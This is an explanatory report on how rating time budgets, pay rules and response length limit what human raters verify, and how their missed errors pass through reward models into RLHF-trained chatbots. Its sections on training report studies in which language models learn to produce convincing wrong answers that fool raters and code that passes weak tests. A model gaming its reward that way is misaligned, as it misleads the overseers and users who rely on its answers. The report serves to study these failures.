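# How time limits, effort and output length restrict what human raters check

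## How human ratings are made and used

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, pay people called raters to score, compare or correct the models' outputs. Developers use these judgments to train models and compare them, and consult them before releasing a model. These uses all depend on raters noticing problems in the outputs. But a rater often has only a few minutes to judge an answer that can contain dozens of factual statements or lines of code, and the score applies to the whole answer, including any parts the rater didn't check.

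### One item, from the prompt to the trained model

Raters work on items, each usually a prompt with two responses to compare. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released more than 40,000 such items for the chip company Nvidia in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, along with the guidelines their raters followed. They took prompts from real chatbot conversations and had two models from a set of 17 answer each one. Three to five raters then judged every pair independently. Each rater chose one of seven options and justified the choice in a sentence or two. Six of the options ranged from "much better" for the first response to "much better" for the second, and the seventh was for pairs in which neither response was valid. The record of which response a rater judged better is called a preference label.

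The guidelines put overall helpfulness first, then correctness and completeness, then clarity. In one of their examples, a user asks who won Euro 2024. The first response gives Spain, on July 13 in Munich, and the second gives England, on July 14 in Berlin. Spain won on July 14 in Berlin, so the first response contains two errors and the second only one. The guidelines still rank the first higher because the user asked about the winner. Each response makes three checkable claims, meaning statements or steps that a person can verify separately. A rater who does not follow football cannot tell from the wording which winner is right. Wang and colleagues encouraged their raters to search the web for such facts and barred them from using language models.

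The average response in the dataset is 1,695 characters long and the conversation before it is 2,638, so a rater comparing two responses has about a thousand words to read before looking anything up. The rater has to fit all the reading and checking into the time budget (T), the time allowed or paid for on one item. Raters can often see the clock. The rating screen that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, shows the total time at the top (Ouyang et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

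Wang and colleagues then merged the labels. They coded the six preferences from −3 to 3, kept the three closest labels on each item, dropped items where those three differed by more than two points, and averaged the labels that remained for each item. This filtering removes careless answers, but it can also remove a careful one. Suppose four raters go by their general impression and score a pair −2, −2, −2 and −1 in favour of the first response, while a fifth looks up its central fact, finds it false and scores +3. Filtering would keep the three −2s and discard the fifth rater's score. Wang and colleagues report high agreement between raters (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect) and credit it partly to this filtering, but raters may also agree because they all skipped the same check.

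The labels next go into a reward model, a model trained on human labels to predict how raters would score an output. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, r. Under the usual rule, the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two such numbers gives the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

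Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the loss, −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected), across all the labels. Suppose the model scores A one point above B, which means it predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time. The loss is then 0.31 for a label that prefers A and 1.31 for a label that prefers B, and the label for B narrows the gap between the scores almost three times as strongly as the label for A widens it. A mistaken label that contradicts a correct score therefore has more effect than a correct label that confirms it. The calculation doesn't include the rater's reasons or whether the rater checked anything.

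A comparison also doesn't record how strongly a rater prefers one output to the other. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which raters always value one kind of output at 1. They value another kind at 10 when they see its merit, which happens 40% of the time, and at 0 when they overlook it. The second kind has a higher average value, 4 against 1, but loses most comparisons with the first.

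In the last step the developer trains the language model itself. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model to score well on a reward model built from human labels. The model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

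$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives response y to prompt x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues collected human rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train their reward model. They then ran 256,000 rounds of reinforcement learning on a separate set of about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels at all. The reward model stood in for the rater in every one of those rounds, including any habit of the raters that it had picked up.

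*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) explains that some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, train directly on the preference labels without a separate reward model. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), companies usually keep updating the preference data and reward models rather than running the pipeline only once. In both cases, the training signal still comes from the labels.

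### Reading, judging and verifying

A rater can read a response, judge its style and plausibility, or verify its claims. Reading is enough to notice that the response is off topic or breaks off halfway. Judging style and plausibility means asking whether it is clear and sounds knowledgeable. Verifying means opening a source, redoing a calculation or running the code. This takes the most time, but it is the only way to tell a false claim from a true one when the answer is confident and well organised. Verification coverage (c) is the share of an item's checkable claims that the rater verifies. Raters can miss errors even in the claims they check, and sensitivity (s) is the probability that a rater recognises such an error.

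*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) examines what an overall score captures. One group of crowdworkers marked model outputs for ten kinds of error, and a separate group scored the same outputs for quality from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors and errors in representing the user's request lowered it much less. In an attention check, one of the two responses on screen belonged to a different prompt, and raters scored that response lower more than 97% of the time. This shows that they were reading the responses, but a rater can pass this check without verifying any facts.

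In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write more or less assertively. They also carefully labelled 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rate. The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger when the text was assertive. The researchers knew what they were testing, and they concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if raters relied on tone instead of checking.

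Evidence about citations is more mixed. In *Search Arena* (2025), a study of people comparing models that search the web, citations that supported a claim raised a response's standing (a coefficient of 0.29), and irrelevant citations raised it almost as much (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. In *SciArena* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, users comparing answers to scientific questions clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, made by 102 researchers, and found that these researchers mildly disliked extra citations. In a smaller dataset, doctoral-level raters also favoured responses less when the citations in the text did not match the reference list.

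The difference is probably due partly to who the raters were. Experts can make some checks with almost no effort, since a researcher may already know what a cited paper found. Raters can also spot a mismatch between the text and the reference list without opening any source. In both datasets that Hou and colleagues studied, the raters had access to the cited sources, but we can't infer from this how many they read.

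### Limits of effort and limits of ability

A rater can miss an error through lack of effort, when more time, attention or care would have revealed it, or through a lack of ability that no amount of time would fix. Casper and colleagues similarly class simple mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable, and cases in which people judge badly even with full information and extended time as fundamental. They also note that raters paid per example have a reason to cut corners. More time, different pay or help with checking can ease the limits of effort.

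To detect a rater's error, a researcher needs something to compare the rater's answer with. A gold label is a reference judgment treated as correct, usually made with more time, expertise or evidence. Gold labels suit questions of fact. Coyne points out that developers often supply them, and that testing raters against them then measures agreement with the developer. That makes little sense when the aim is to learn what the public prefers, because a preference for one poem over another, for example, is hard to call an error.

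In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared raters' quick labels with gold labels. In one task, raters had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was correct. They saw the passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and a model's argument for its chosen answer. The gold labels came from three to five people who worked without a time limit. In the other task, raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and the gold label came from running an average of 34 tests. Raters earned a bonus for correct decisions.

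Time looks like the constraint on the passage questions, because the raters used their full three minutes and the existence of the gold labels suggests that the questions were within human ability. But the untimed evaluators answered the questions without seeing the trained model's argument, and we do not know how well they would have done if they had seen it. One of the study's reward models learned from people told to do their best without time constraints, and training against it still produced a model whose wrong answers fooled raters more often. Those people may have stopped early or been unable to see the faults, or the reward model may have failed to learn what they knew.

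Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which raters missed over half of the critical errors in summaries despite having unlimited time. The raters may have lacked the ability to find the errors, or they may have stopped after a few minutes. Telling these explanations apart requires recording how long raters actually spent and testing whether they miss fewer errors when they spend longer. Difficult tasks also blur the line between limited time and limited ability, which Casper and colleagues themselves call soft. If an engineer would need a day to understand a program, a rater with ten minutes can no more follow it than a program that nobody could understand.

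### What a missed error costs

The same missed error does different damage depending on what the developer does with the rating.

Training amplifies raters' errors. If raters reward a convincing but false kind of answer, the reward model learns to reward it too, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce more answers of that kind. Wen and colleagues measured this effect with the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accept as correct. With a reward model trained on general chatbot preferences, the rate rose from 46.7% before RLHF to 70.2% after. With the reward model trained on the untimed judgments, it rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and on the programming task it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. When the researchers trained directly against the gold labels instead, correctness improved and the models misled raters far less often, which suggests that the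 reward caused the problem.

When developers compare models, missed errors distort the result to the extent that raters miss more of one model's errors than another's. Suppose two models each make 20 factual errors in 100 answers, and raters catch half of the first model's errors but only a quarter of the second's, because the second writes more smoothly. The raters then count ten errors for the first model and five for the second, so the second looks twice as reliable even though both made 20. Wen and colleagues observed something similar after RLHF, when human approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed.

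Developers may also ask raters for different things at different stages. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so labels from one stage are a poor substitute for labels from the other.

The release decision comes last, so an error missed there reaches users. A high average score is of little help to a developer looking for a rare but serious fault, since even one missed case can matter. Much less evidence exists on ratings at this stage. Wen and colleagues note that developers can usually tell when training has gone wrong by looking over a few examples, but warn that answers that mislead raters can also mislead developers. They did not test this on actual release decisions.

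### Where programs have replaced raters

For some tasks, developers no longer need a person to supply the reward. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs tests on a piece of code, and the model receives a reward only if it passes. *RLBFF* (2025), another Nvidia paper, describes this method and RLHF as the two main forms of reinforcement learning used on language models after their initial training. The guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends making a task verifiable wherever possible, because a program is inexpensive to run, returns the same result every time and is hard to game when it checks what the developer wants.

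An automatic check with low coverage can miss errors much as a hurried rater does. In the programming half of their experiment, Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they used a program that ran only the two simplest tests. They chose it to imitate their raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Training against this check produced faulty programs that also passed the raters' own tests.

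People still judge tasks whose answers no program can check. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that verifiable rewards have succeeded in mathematics and code that are easy to check. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats these rewards as a complement to RLHF, which remains necessary for subjective or context-dependent tasks. Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story. Many requests combine both kinds of task. A travel plan or a summary of medical research has a tone and emphasis that only a person can judge, and also contains facts that someone should look up.

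Developers increasingly use other language models to rate responses in this middle ground. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rewards based on rubrics, in which a model scores a response against a list of explicit criteria, and notes that training then depends heavily on the quality of that judge. Replacing human raters with models does not by itself add verification. The model judges that Hou and colleagues tested could not open the cited sources, and the content of the responses swayed them more than it swayed the human raters. In 2025, Wang and colleagues observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, even though they had the strongest models.

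## From minutes per item to the chance of catching an error

A rater has to read an item before checking it, so the time left for verification depends on the time budget and the length of the text. A simple model uses these quantities to estimate the chance that a rater catches an error, and then the chance that the preference label is right.

### Coverage under a time budget

Let R be the time a rater needs to read an item, N the number of checkable claims in it, and τ (tau) the average number of minutes one check takes. After reading, the rater has T − R minutes left, which is enough for (T − R)/τ checks. Dividing by N gives the verification coverage:

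$$c = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\ T-R)}{N\tau}\right)$$

The "max" keeps coverage at 0 when a rater runs out of time while still reading, and the "min" caps it at 1 when there is time to spare.

Assume for now that the rater picks claims to check at random. The rater then checks any particular false claim with probability c and, having checked it, recognises the error with probability s, the sensitivity. The chance of catching a single error is therefore cs. With k errors in the item, the chance of catching at least one is about

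$$1-(1-cs)^k$$

This slightly understates the true figure because it treats the errors as independent, whereas a rater who never checks the same claim twice covers more claims.

Suppose a rater compares two 500-word responses that contain 50 claims in total, reads 200 words a minute, needs one minute per check and has a sensitivity of 0.8. Reading takes five minutes. In 30 minutes, the rater has time to check 25 of the claims, so coverage c is 0.5 and the chance of catching a single error is 0.40. In 15 minutes, the rater can check only ten claims, so coverage falls to 0.2 and the chance of catching the error to 0.16. Halving the time cuts coverage by more than half because reading takes five minutes either way.

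If both responses are twice as long and the time limit is still 15 minutes, reading takes ten minutes and leaves time for five checks. There are now 100 claims, so coverage is 0.05 and the chance of catching a single error is 0.04. Doubling the length cuts coverage to a quarter because the rater makes half as many checks on twice as many claims. At 3,000 words in total, reading would take the entire 15 minutes.

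Raters are more likely to find at least one error in an output that contains many. If the longer item contained five errors, the rater would have an 18% chance of finding at least one, compared with 4% if it contained only one.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, analyse a similar model, in which a reviewer checks b of the n claims in an AI-generated text and f of the claims are false. They assume that every check is perfect, so the reviewer misses all the false claims with probability

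$$\frac{\binom{n-f}{b}}{\binom{n}{b}}$$

They tested this by simulating a reviewer on texts assembled from claims with known labels. When the reviewer checked five claims in a text with two false ones, it missed both in 22% of trials on 10-claim texts and 88% on 80-claim texts. The approximate formula above gives 25% and 88%.

Bańka and Chudziak also calculate how likely a text that passes is to be reliable. If half of all texts are reliable, a 10-claim text that passes five checks has an 82% chance of being reliable. For an 80-claim text the chance is 53%, so passing is almost no evidence of reliability. To keep the chance at 80%, the reviewer would have to check 5 claims out of 10, but 40 out of 80. The decline is much smaller, from 82% to 76%, when a fifth of the claims are false at every length. Their reviewer makes five checks however long the text is. A rater with a time limit also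 has less time for checks when the text takes longer to read, so coverage falls faster than in their simulations.

### Measured values for the inputs

The assumed reading speed is a little slow. Brysbaert (2024), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute. With that figure, coverage in the 15-minute case rises only from 0.20 to 0.22.

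The time per check makes a much larger difference, and one minute is probably optimistic. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had three professional annotators judge claims from chatbot answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. Each judgment took about three minutes, even though the researchers had collected up to ten web pages for every claim. That time included recording the evidence and rating the claim's importance, which an ordinary rater might not have to do, but an ordinary rater also has to search for sources. In a trial for *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), a fully focused annotator who had to gather the evidence needed more than four hours for one document of about 400 words and 20 sentences.

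If each check takes three minutes, coverage in the example falls to 0.17 for the 30-minute budget and 0.07 for the 15-minute one. The chances of catching a single error are then 0.13 and 0.05.

There is less evidence on sensitivity. Niwa and colleagues gave two more annotators 50 of the claims, along with the passage behind each original judgment, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of the claims. This suggests that people rarely misjudge a claim once they have the right passage, although annotators can agree and still be wrong. Finding the passage is harder. For *VeriTrail* (2025), annotators received nine or ten relevant articles per claim, and some still missed evidence or made mistakes. Where at least one annotator was unsure, agreement fell to 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A sensitivity of 0.8 therefore seems plausible, but it will vary with the kind of claim.

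Even a rater who checks every claim once catches a single error only with probability s, the rater's sensitivity. Checking claims at random, without tracking which ones have been checked, is far less efficient. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a schedule with 100 requirements and a person who carries out each check correctly 90% of the time. If that person picks a requirement at random each round, with repeats allowed, it takes more than 300 passed checks to reduce the risk of missing a single violation to 5%. Going down the list once would take 100 checks and leave a 10% risk. Industrial engineers also distinguish random from systematic search when they model how long an inspector should look at a part, as in *Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy*.

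### From a caught error to the label

To see what this does to a preference label, suppose that only one of the two responses contains an error and that they are otherwise equally good. A rater who catches the error chooses the other response. A rater who misses it chooses the flawed response with some probability w. The label is then right with probability

$$P(\text{right}) = cs + (1-cs)(1-w)$$

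If a rater who misses the error has no other reason to prefer either response, they choose at random and w is 0.5. But the flawed response may also look better than the correct one, which would push w above 0.5. The table compares w values of 0.5 and 0.6.

| Item and budget | Coverage (c) | Chance of catching the error (cs) | Label right, w = 0.5 | Label right, w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 words, 30 minutes | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
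| 1,000 words, 15 minutes | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.496 |
| 2,000 words, 15 minutes | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.424 |

In the coin-flip column, labels get worse as coverage falls, but they never drop below one half. In the last column they do. The label is more often right than wrong only if

$$cs > 1-\frac{1}{2w}$$

which for a w of 0.6 means a chance of catching the error above one in six. The 15-minute rater falls just short, and so would the 30-minute rater if each check took three minutes.

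For some errors, w is likely to exceed one half. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, common sources of error in preference data include raters preferring fluent wrong answers and seeing longer answers as more helpful. An invented date or statistic can also make a response seem better informed than one that leaves the detail out. Other errors come with clumsy writing or visible confusion. For these, w will be below one half, because a rater who misses the error may still choose the right response for its style. Estimating w therefore requires data, and its value probably differs between kinds of error within the same dataset.

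### Noise and bias

When w is 0.5, raters who miss the error split evenly between the two responses. Their votes add noise that cancels out over many labels, while every rater who catches the error votes for the correct response, so the correct response gradually gains a lead. When w is 0.6, raters who miss the error tend to choose the flawed response. If too few raters catch the error to outweigh that tendency, the result is biased, and the flawed response wins more reliably as the developer collects more labels.

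Majority votes among raters follow Condorcet's jury theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains. If every voter independently has the same probability of being right, and that probability is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 1 as the group grows, because the share of correct votes approaches that probability. If the probability is below one half, the majority's chance of being right approaches 0. In the 2,000-word example, a majority of 101 labels would be right about 66% of the time with the coin flip and about 6% of the time with a w of 0.6. With 1,001 labels, the first figure rises to about 90% and the second falls to practically zero.

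Averaging out noise can take a great many labels. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives an upper limit on the chance that a majority of n labels is wrong:

$$2e^{-n(1-2\eta)^2/2}$$

where η is the average share of wrong labels. In the coin-flip case, 1 − 2η equals cs, so the number of labels needed grows with 1/(cs)². To guarantee that the majority is wrong no more than 5% of the time, this formula requires 47 labels from raters with 30 minutes each, or 289 from raters with 15 minutes. That is about 24 hours of work in total for the longer budget and 72 hours for the shorter one. The guarantee is cautious and fewer labels would usually do, but the shorter budget would still cost more.

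Developers rarely collect more than a few labels per item, so most of the averaging happens inside the reward model, which learns from many similar items at once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap that best fits a set of labels is the logarithm of P/(1 − P), where P is the share of labels that favour the correct response. Noise shrinks this gap towards zero, and bias can reverse it. For the 2,000-word items, the correct response would score 0.08 points higher with the coin flip and 0.31 points lower with a w of 0.6.

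Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels show the shrinking. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a growing share of the data, and the reward model's predictions drifted towards 50%. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) corrupted a quarter of the labels at random, which lowered a reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark only from 84.3% to 80.4%. That is reassuring about moderate noise, but the example is much noisier, because the 15-minute rater misses the error 84% of the time and then labels at random. Real datasets should be less noisy overall than the example, because they also contain many pairs that raters can judge correctly without checking anything.

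Even noise averages out poorly if raters make the same mistakes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, illustrate this with a related problem, the possibility that stressful working conditions shift raters' preferences. In their example, if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 under shared conditions, and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, their labels carry as much information as those of about 48 independent raters. A systematic shift survives averaging in any case, and the correlation doesn't change its size. They present this as a hypothesis, and nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

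Time limits could produce a similar correlation. If five raters each independently check a random fifth of the claims, together they will cover about 67% on average. But if all five check the same fifth, perhaps because those claims come first, they cover only 20%. All five would then be guessing at even odds about an error elsewhere in the text, and hiring a sixth rater with the same habits wouldn't help.

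### Which claims raters choose to check

Raters are more likely to look up a statement that seems doubtful, so their choice of claims isn't random. This helps if false statements tend to seem doubtful. Suppose that the 15-minute rater still checks only ten of the 50 claims, but that the false one has a 60% chance of being among them. The chance of catching it triples, from 0.16 to 0.48. But if the false claim is more plausible than most of the true ones, and has only a 5% chance of being among the ten, the chance of catching it drops to 0.04. The chance of catching an error depends on the share of false claims that raters check, which can be far above or below the share of all claims they check. Bańka and Chudziak leave this kind of selective checking to future research.

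When two responses disagree about a fact, at least one must be wrong, so the disagreements are a good place for a rater to start checking. Comparing responses doesn't help the rater catch an error that both share, or a false detail that only one mentions.

Raters can also begin with the claims that matter most. Niwa and colleagues found that only 25% of the claims in their chatbot answers addressed the question directly, while 65% were supplementary. Answers averaged 11.3 claims, so a pair contained about six direct ones. Checking those at three minutes each would take about 17 minutes, which fits into half an hour but not into 15 minutes. The rater would catch the mistakes most likely to harm the user but miss most mistakes overall, because only 28% of the false claims that Niwa and colleagues identified were direct answers.

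Some errors don't require a check at all. A reader may notice an impossible date or a sum that obviously doesn't add up, and an expert will notice more. If reading alone reveals an error with probability v, the total chance of catching it becomes

$$v + (1-v)cs$$

With an assumed v of 0.2, the 15-minute rater catches the error 33% of the time in the shorter item and 23% in the longer one, up from 16% and 4%. If the rater has time to finish reading, the chance of catching the error is therefore at least v. The model's pessimistic figures apply mainly to errors that look fine on the page.

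One source often settles several claims, which also reduces the average time per check. The annotators in Niwa and colleagues' study could confirm or refute about 1,180 claims using 667 different pages, or nearly two claims per page. If finding a page takes 45 seconds and comparing a claim with it takes 15, a rater who can use each page for two claims would check 16 claims in ten minutes, compared with 10 if each claim needed its own page. This would raise coverage in the 15-minute case from 0.20 to 0.32.

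### Contradictions between distant passages

The model so far assumes that a rater can check each claim separately, so the work grows in proportion to N. Contradictions are different. Page 1 of a report may give one figure for a company's revenue and page 9 another, and neither looks wrong by itself. A rater who wants to rule out every such conflict has to compare each claim with every other claim in the response, which makes

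$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

comparisons. Each response in the example has 25 claims and therefore 300 pairs, so the rater faces 600 pairs in total. When the responses double in length, the total rises to 2,450. At an assumed five seconds per pair, the work grows from 50 minutes to almost three and a half hours.

Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026), in *No More Free Lunch*, use this difference to classify tasks for language models. Finding one fact among 100 documents takes at most 100 checks, while finding every contradiction between them can take 4,950, one for each pair. They trained a small language model separately on 22 tasks and increased the input from about 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. Average performance fell by 13% on tasks whose work grows in proportion to length and by 40% on tasks whose work grows faster. People read differently from language models, but they face the same growth in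 comparisons and also have to remember earlier passages. A study of children's reading, *Children's comprehension monitoring of multiple situational dimensions of a narrative*, explains that readers overlook an inconsistency when they no longer have the information it contradicts in memory. Adults reading a long response under time pressure may well have the same difficulty.

In practice, a rater can skip most pairs, because a claim about revenue can't contradict a claim about the weather. Comparing each claim only with the few on the same subject reduces the number of comparisons to roughly N times a small number. Taking notes also helps. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) asks AI agents to find 15 conflicting memos among 700. There, reading everything once and entering the facts in a table is more efficient than searching the collection again for every suspicious claim. A human rater could similarly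 list names, dates and figures while reading, but this slows reading and leaves less time for checking facts against outside sources.

Some contradictions appear only when three or more claims are considered together. Suppose a response says in different places that a project began in March, took four months and finished in May of the same year. Any two of these statements are compatible, but the three can't all be true. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, prove that a set of claims can be inconsistent even when every pair in it is consistent. Even a rater who compared every pair therefore couldn't be sure that a response had no contradictions.

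## Time limits and pay rules in rating work

Much of the public information about raters' working conditions concerns people employed by contractors that supply labour to AI developers. A contractor can limit how much raters check by allowing little time per item, or by setting pay so that raters earn less if they work slowly. Most of the evidence about these rules comes from raters and from internal documents that journalists obtained.

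### Reported deadlines and timers

For the Bloomberg article *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, Alba (2023) interviewed six people who rated answers for Bard, the predecessor of Google's Gemini chatbot. They worked for contractors such as Appen and Accenture, where pay could be as low as $14 an hour. Internal documents set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. The professional annotators in Niwa and colleagues' study took about three minutes to judge a single claim, with the evidence already collected. At 200 words a minute, reading a 600-word answer would take all three minutes, leaving no time to check it.

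The guidelines also required only light checking. Raters had to make sure that responses contained nothing inaccurate or misleading, but could rely on their "current knowledge or quick web search". The instructions for helpfulness ratings included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one example, an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines treated this as a minor error because it hardly affects the answer, so looking up the date would have taken time but should barely change the score. That is reasonable for a film date, but the same workforce also assessed answers about medication doses and state laws, where one wrong detail can do harm.

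Google replied that some of the workers concerned about accuracy may have been rating tone, presentation or other qualities. That may explain some of the short deadlines, since judging tone doesn't require a search, but the guidelines that Alba quotes also told raters to look out for false content. Google added that the ratings do not directly affect its models' output and that it has other ways to promote accuracy. Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater who had written to Congress about the pace of the work, said an automated system flagged raters for taking too long. Google disputed this and said that Appen was responsible for performance reviews. Appen did not respond to Bloomberg, and Accenture said it does not comment on client work.

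*The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reprints a September 2025 Guardian article by Varsha Bansal that describes similar pressure. Bansal interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates Gemini's output. One of them had her time limit cut from 30 minutes per task to 15 about six months after she started. In that time she had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each, sometimes more. If a task contained two such responses, her situation matches the earlier worked example, in which coverage falls from 0.5 to 0.2. With only one response, the same assumptions give a fall from full coverage to 0.5.

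Other GlobalLogic raters described limits that were shorter or changed without warning. Rachael Sawyer had ten minutes for each of dozens of tasks a day. Rebecca Jackson-Artis was first told that quality mattered more than quantity, but managers soon asked why she had spent an hour on one task. Two months later a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done". GlobalLogic declined to comment. Google said that its suppliers employ the raters, and that the ratings help it measure how well its systems work but do not directly affect its algorithms or models. If so, hurried ratings would mainly distort Google's measurements of Gemini's quality, which can still mislead the people who decide what to fix or release.

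The broadest evidence comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 of them. Respondents named 28 different contractors. For 69% of respondents, tasks had an average estimated time (AET), which is the time a rating contractor assigns to a task. More than half of this group felt that AETs were often too short for accurate work. Over 60% skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because of a short AET, and 33% did so every week. Skipping lets careful raters avoid guessing, but it may leave the longest items to the raters most willing to rush.

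In the interviews, a rater at the contractor Telus described having five minutes to decide whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video was three hours long. A rater who took ten minutes would be paid for five. A former worker at Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, recalled that the expected time for essay-length responses was five minutes. Some projects also had a maximum time, often far longer, after which the task expired and paid nothing. A third worker, who checks facts for a Google project, has five minutes per task under what she called "a strict handling time".

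An AET could also become shorter over time if a contractor bases it on how long raters actually take, because raters who hurry to meet one target will lower the next. One rater described not knowing whether she was ahead of her colleagues or behind them, while everyone worked under the same pressure. Raters in that position have a reason to beat the target even if they think it is too short.

These practices can also occur in highly paid work. *Humans in the machine* (2026), published by the Turkish news site Bianet, describes expert work that pays $150 an hour or more. One worker, speaking under a pseudonym, reported that the time allowed for tasks had become shorter and that people lost pay when they overran.

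None of this evidence comes from a random sample. The unions and advocates tested the questions on union members, then recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to take part. But confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation may have kept some raters silent. Journalists face the same selection problem, because dissatisfied workers have more reason to contact them. The documents behind Bloomberg's three-minute figure are stronger evidence than workers' memories, but they show the shortest deadline, not the typical one. Raters can reliably report that they have a timer without knowing how many errors it causes them to miss. The survey is good evidence that AETs are common in this kind of work and that many raters consider them too short, but it didn't measure accuracy.

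### What each pay rule rewards

Casper and colleagues pointed out that raters paid per example have an incentive to cut corners. The strength of this incentive depends on the pay rule. Suppose a contractor allots 15 minutes to an item at $20 an hour, so the rater gets a fixed $5. A rater who spends 30 minutes on the item earns only $10 an hour.

The table applies three pay rules to the earlier pair of 500-word responses, under the same assumptions. The last three columns show what the rater earns per hour of work.

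| Minutes spent | Coverage | Chance of catching a single error | Flat $5 per item | $20 an hour, capped at 15 minutes | $20 an hour, task expires after 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 0.05 | 0.04 | $40 | $20 | $20 |
| 15 | 0.20 | 0.16 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.24 | $15 | $15 | $0 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | $10 | $10 | $0 |

Under flat pay, every check lowers the rater's hourly earnings, even within the 15 minutes. Someone who reads the pair, checks two or three claims and submits after seven and a half minutes earns four times as much per hour as someone who takes half an hour. A cap at the AET removes the reward for rushing, so raters lose nothing by using the full 15 minutes, but any checking after that is unpaid. Expiry is harsher because a rater who runs one minute over loses the whole $5. Raters can't know exactly how long the last search will take, so a cautious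 rater will stop well before the limit.

These figures assume that another item is always waiting. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 66% of workers spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% received pay when none were available. When the queue is empty, a rater on flat pay can spend longer on the current item without losing money, if the timer allows it. But unpaid waiting also gives raters good reason to hurry once work appears, because it lowers their earnings per hour at the computer. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Adding eight hours of unpaid waiting reduces that to $11.76 an hour.

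With hourly pay and no cap, raters would not directly lose money by working carefully, but a contractor can still enforce speed in other ways. One interviewee recalled a meeting where the man in charge of rating projects for Google warned workers to improve their times or lose their jobs. Another called the AET "the almighty driver", especially during layoffs.

Some contractors pay only for work that passes a review. Mint's *An AI job boom?* describes a researcher's interviews with ten data workers in China and Australia, which found that Chinese platforms often pay only after confirming that the work meets their standards, while US platforms generally pay on submission. Reviews can make raters more careful, but only if reviewers notice the extra care. Suppose one more check takes three minutes, or $1 of a rater's time at $20 an hour. On a $5 item, the check is worth the rater's time only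 if it raises the chance of acceptance by at least 20 percentage points, which checking one claim out of 50 will rarely do.

A review based on agreement can discourage raters from reporting errors. According to one GlobalLogic rater in the Guardian article, a second person rated the same cases, and the two met to settle any differences. In her experience, the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their answer. In the earlier example, raters have 15 minutes to judge a 2,000-word pair, and the flawed response looks slightly better than the correct one. A hurried rater chooses the correct response only 42% of the time. A colleague who has found the error would therefore match that rater 42% of the time by reporting it and 58% of the time by ignoring it. If acceptance depends on a match, reporting the error reduces the colleague's expected pay.

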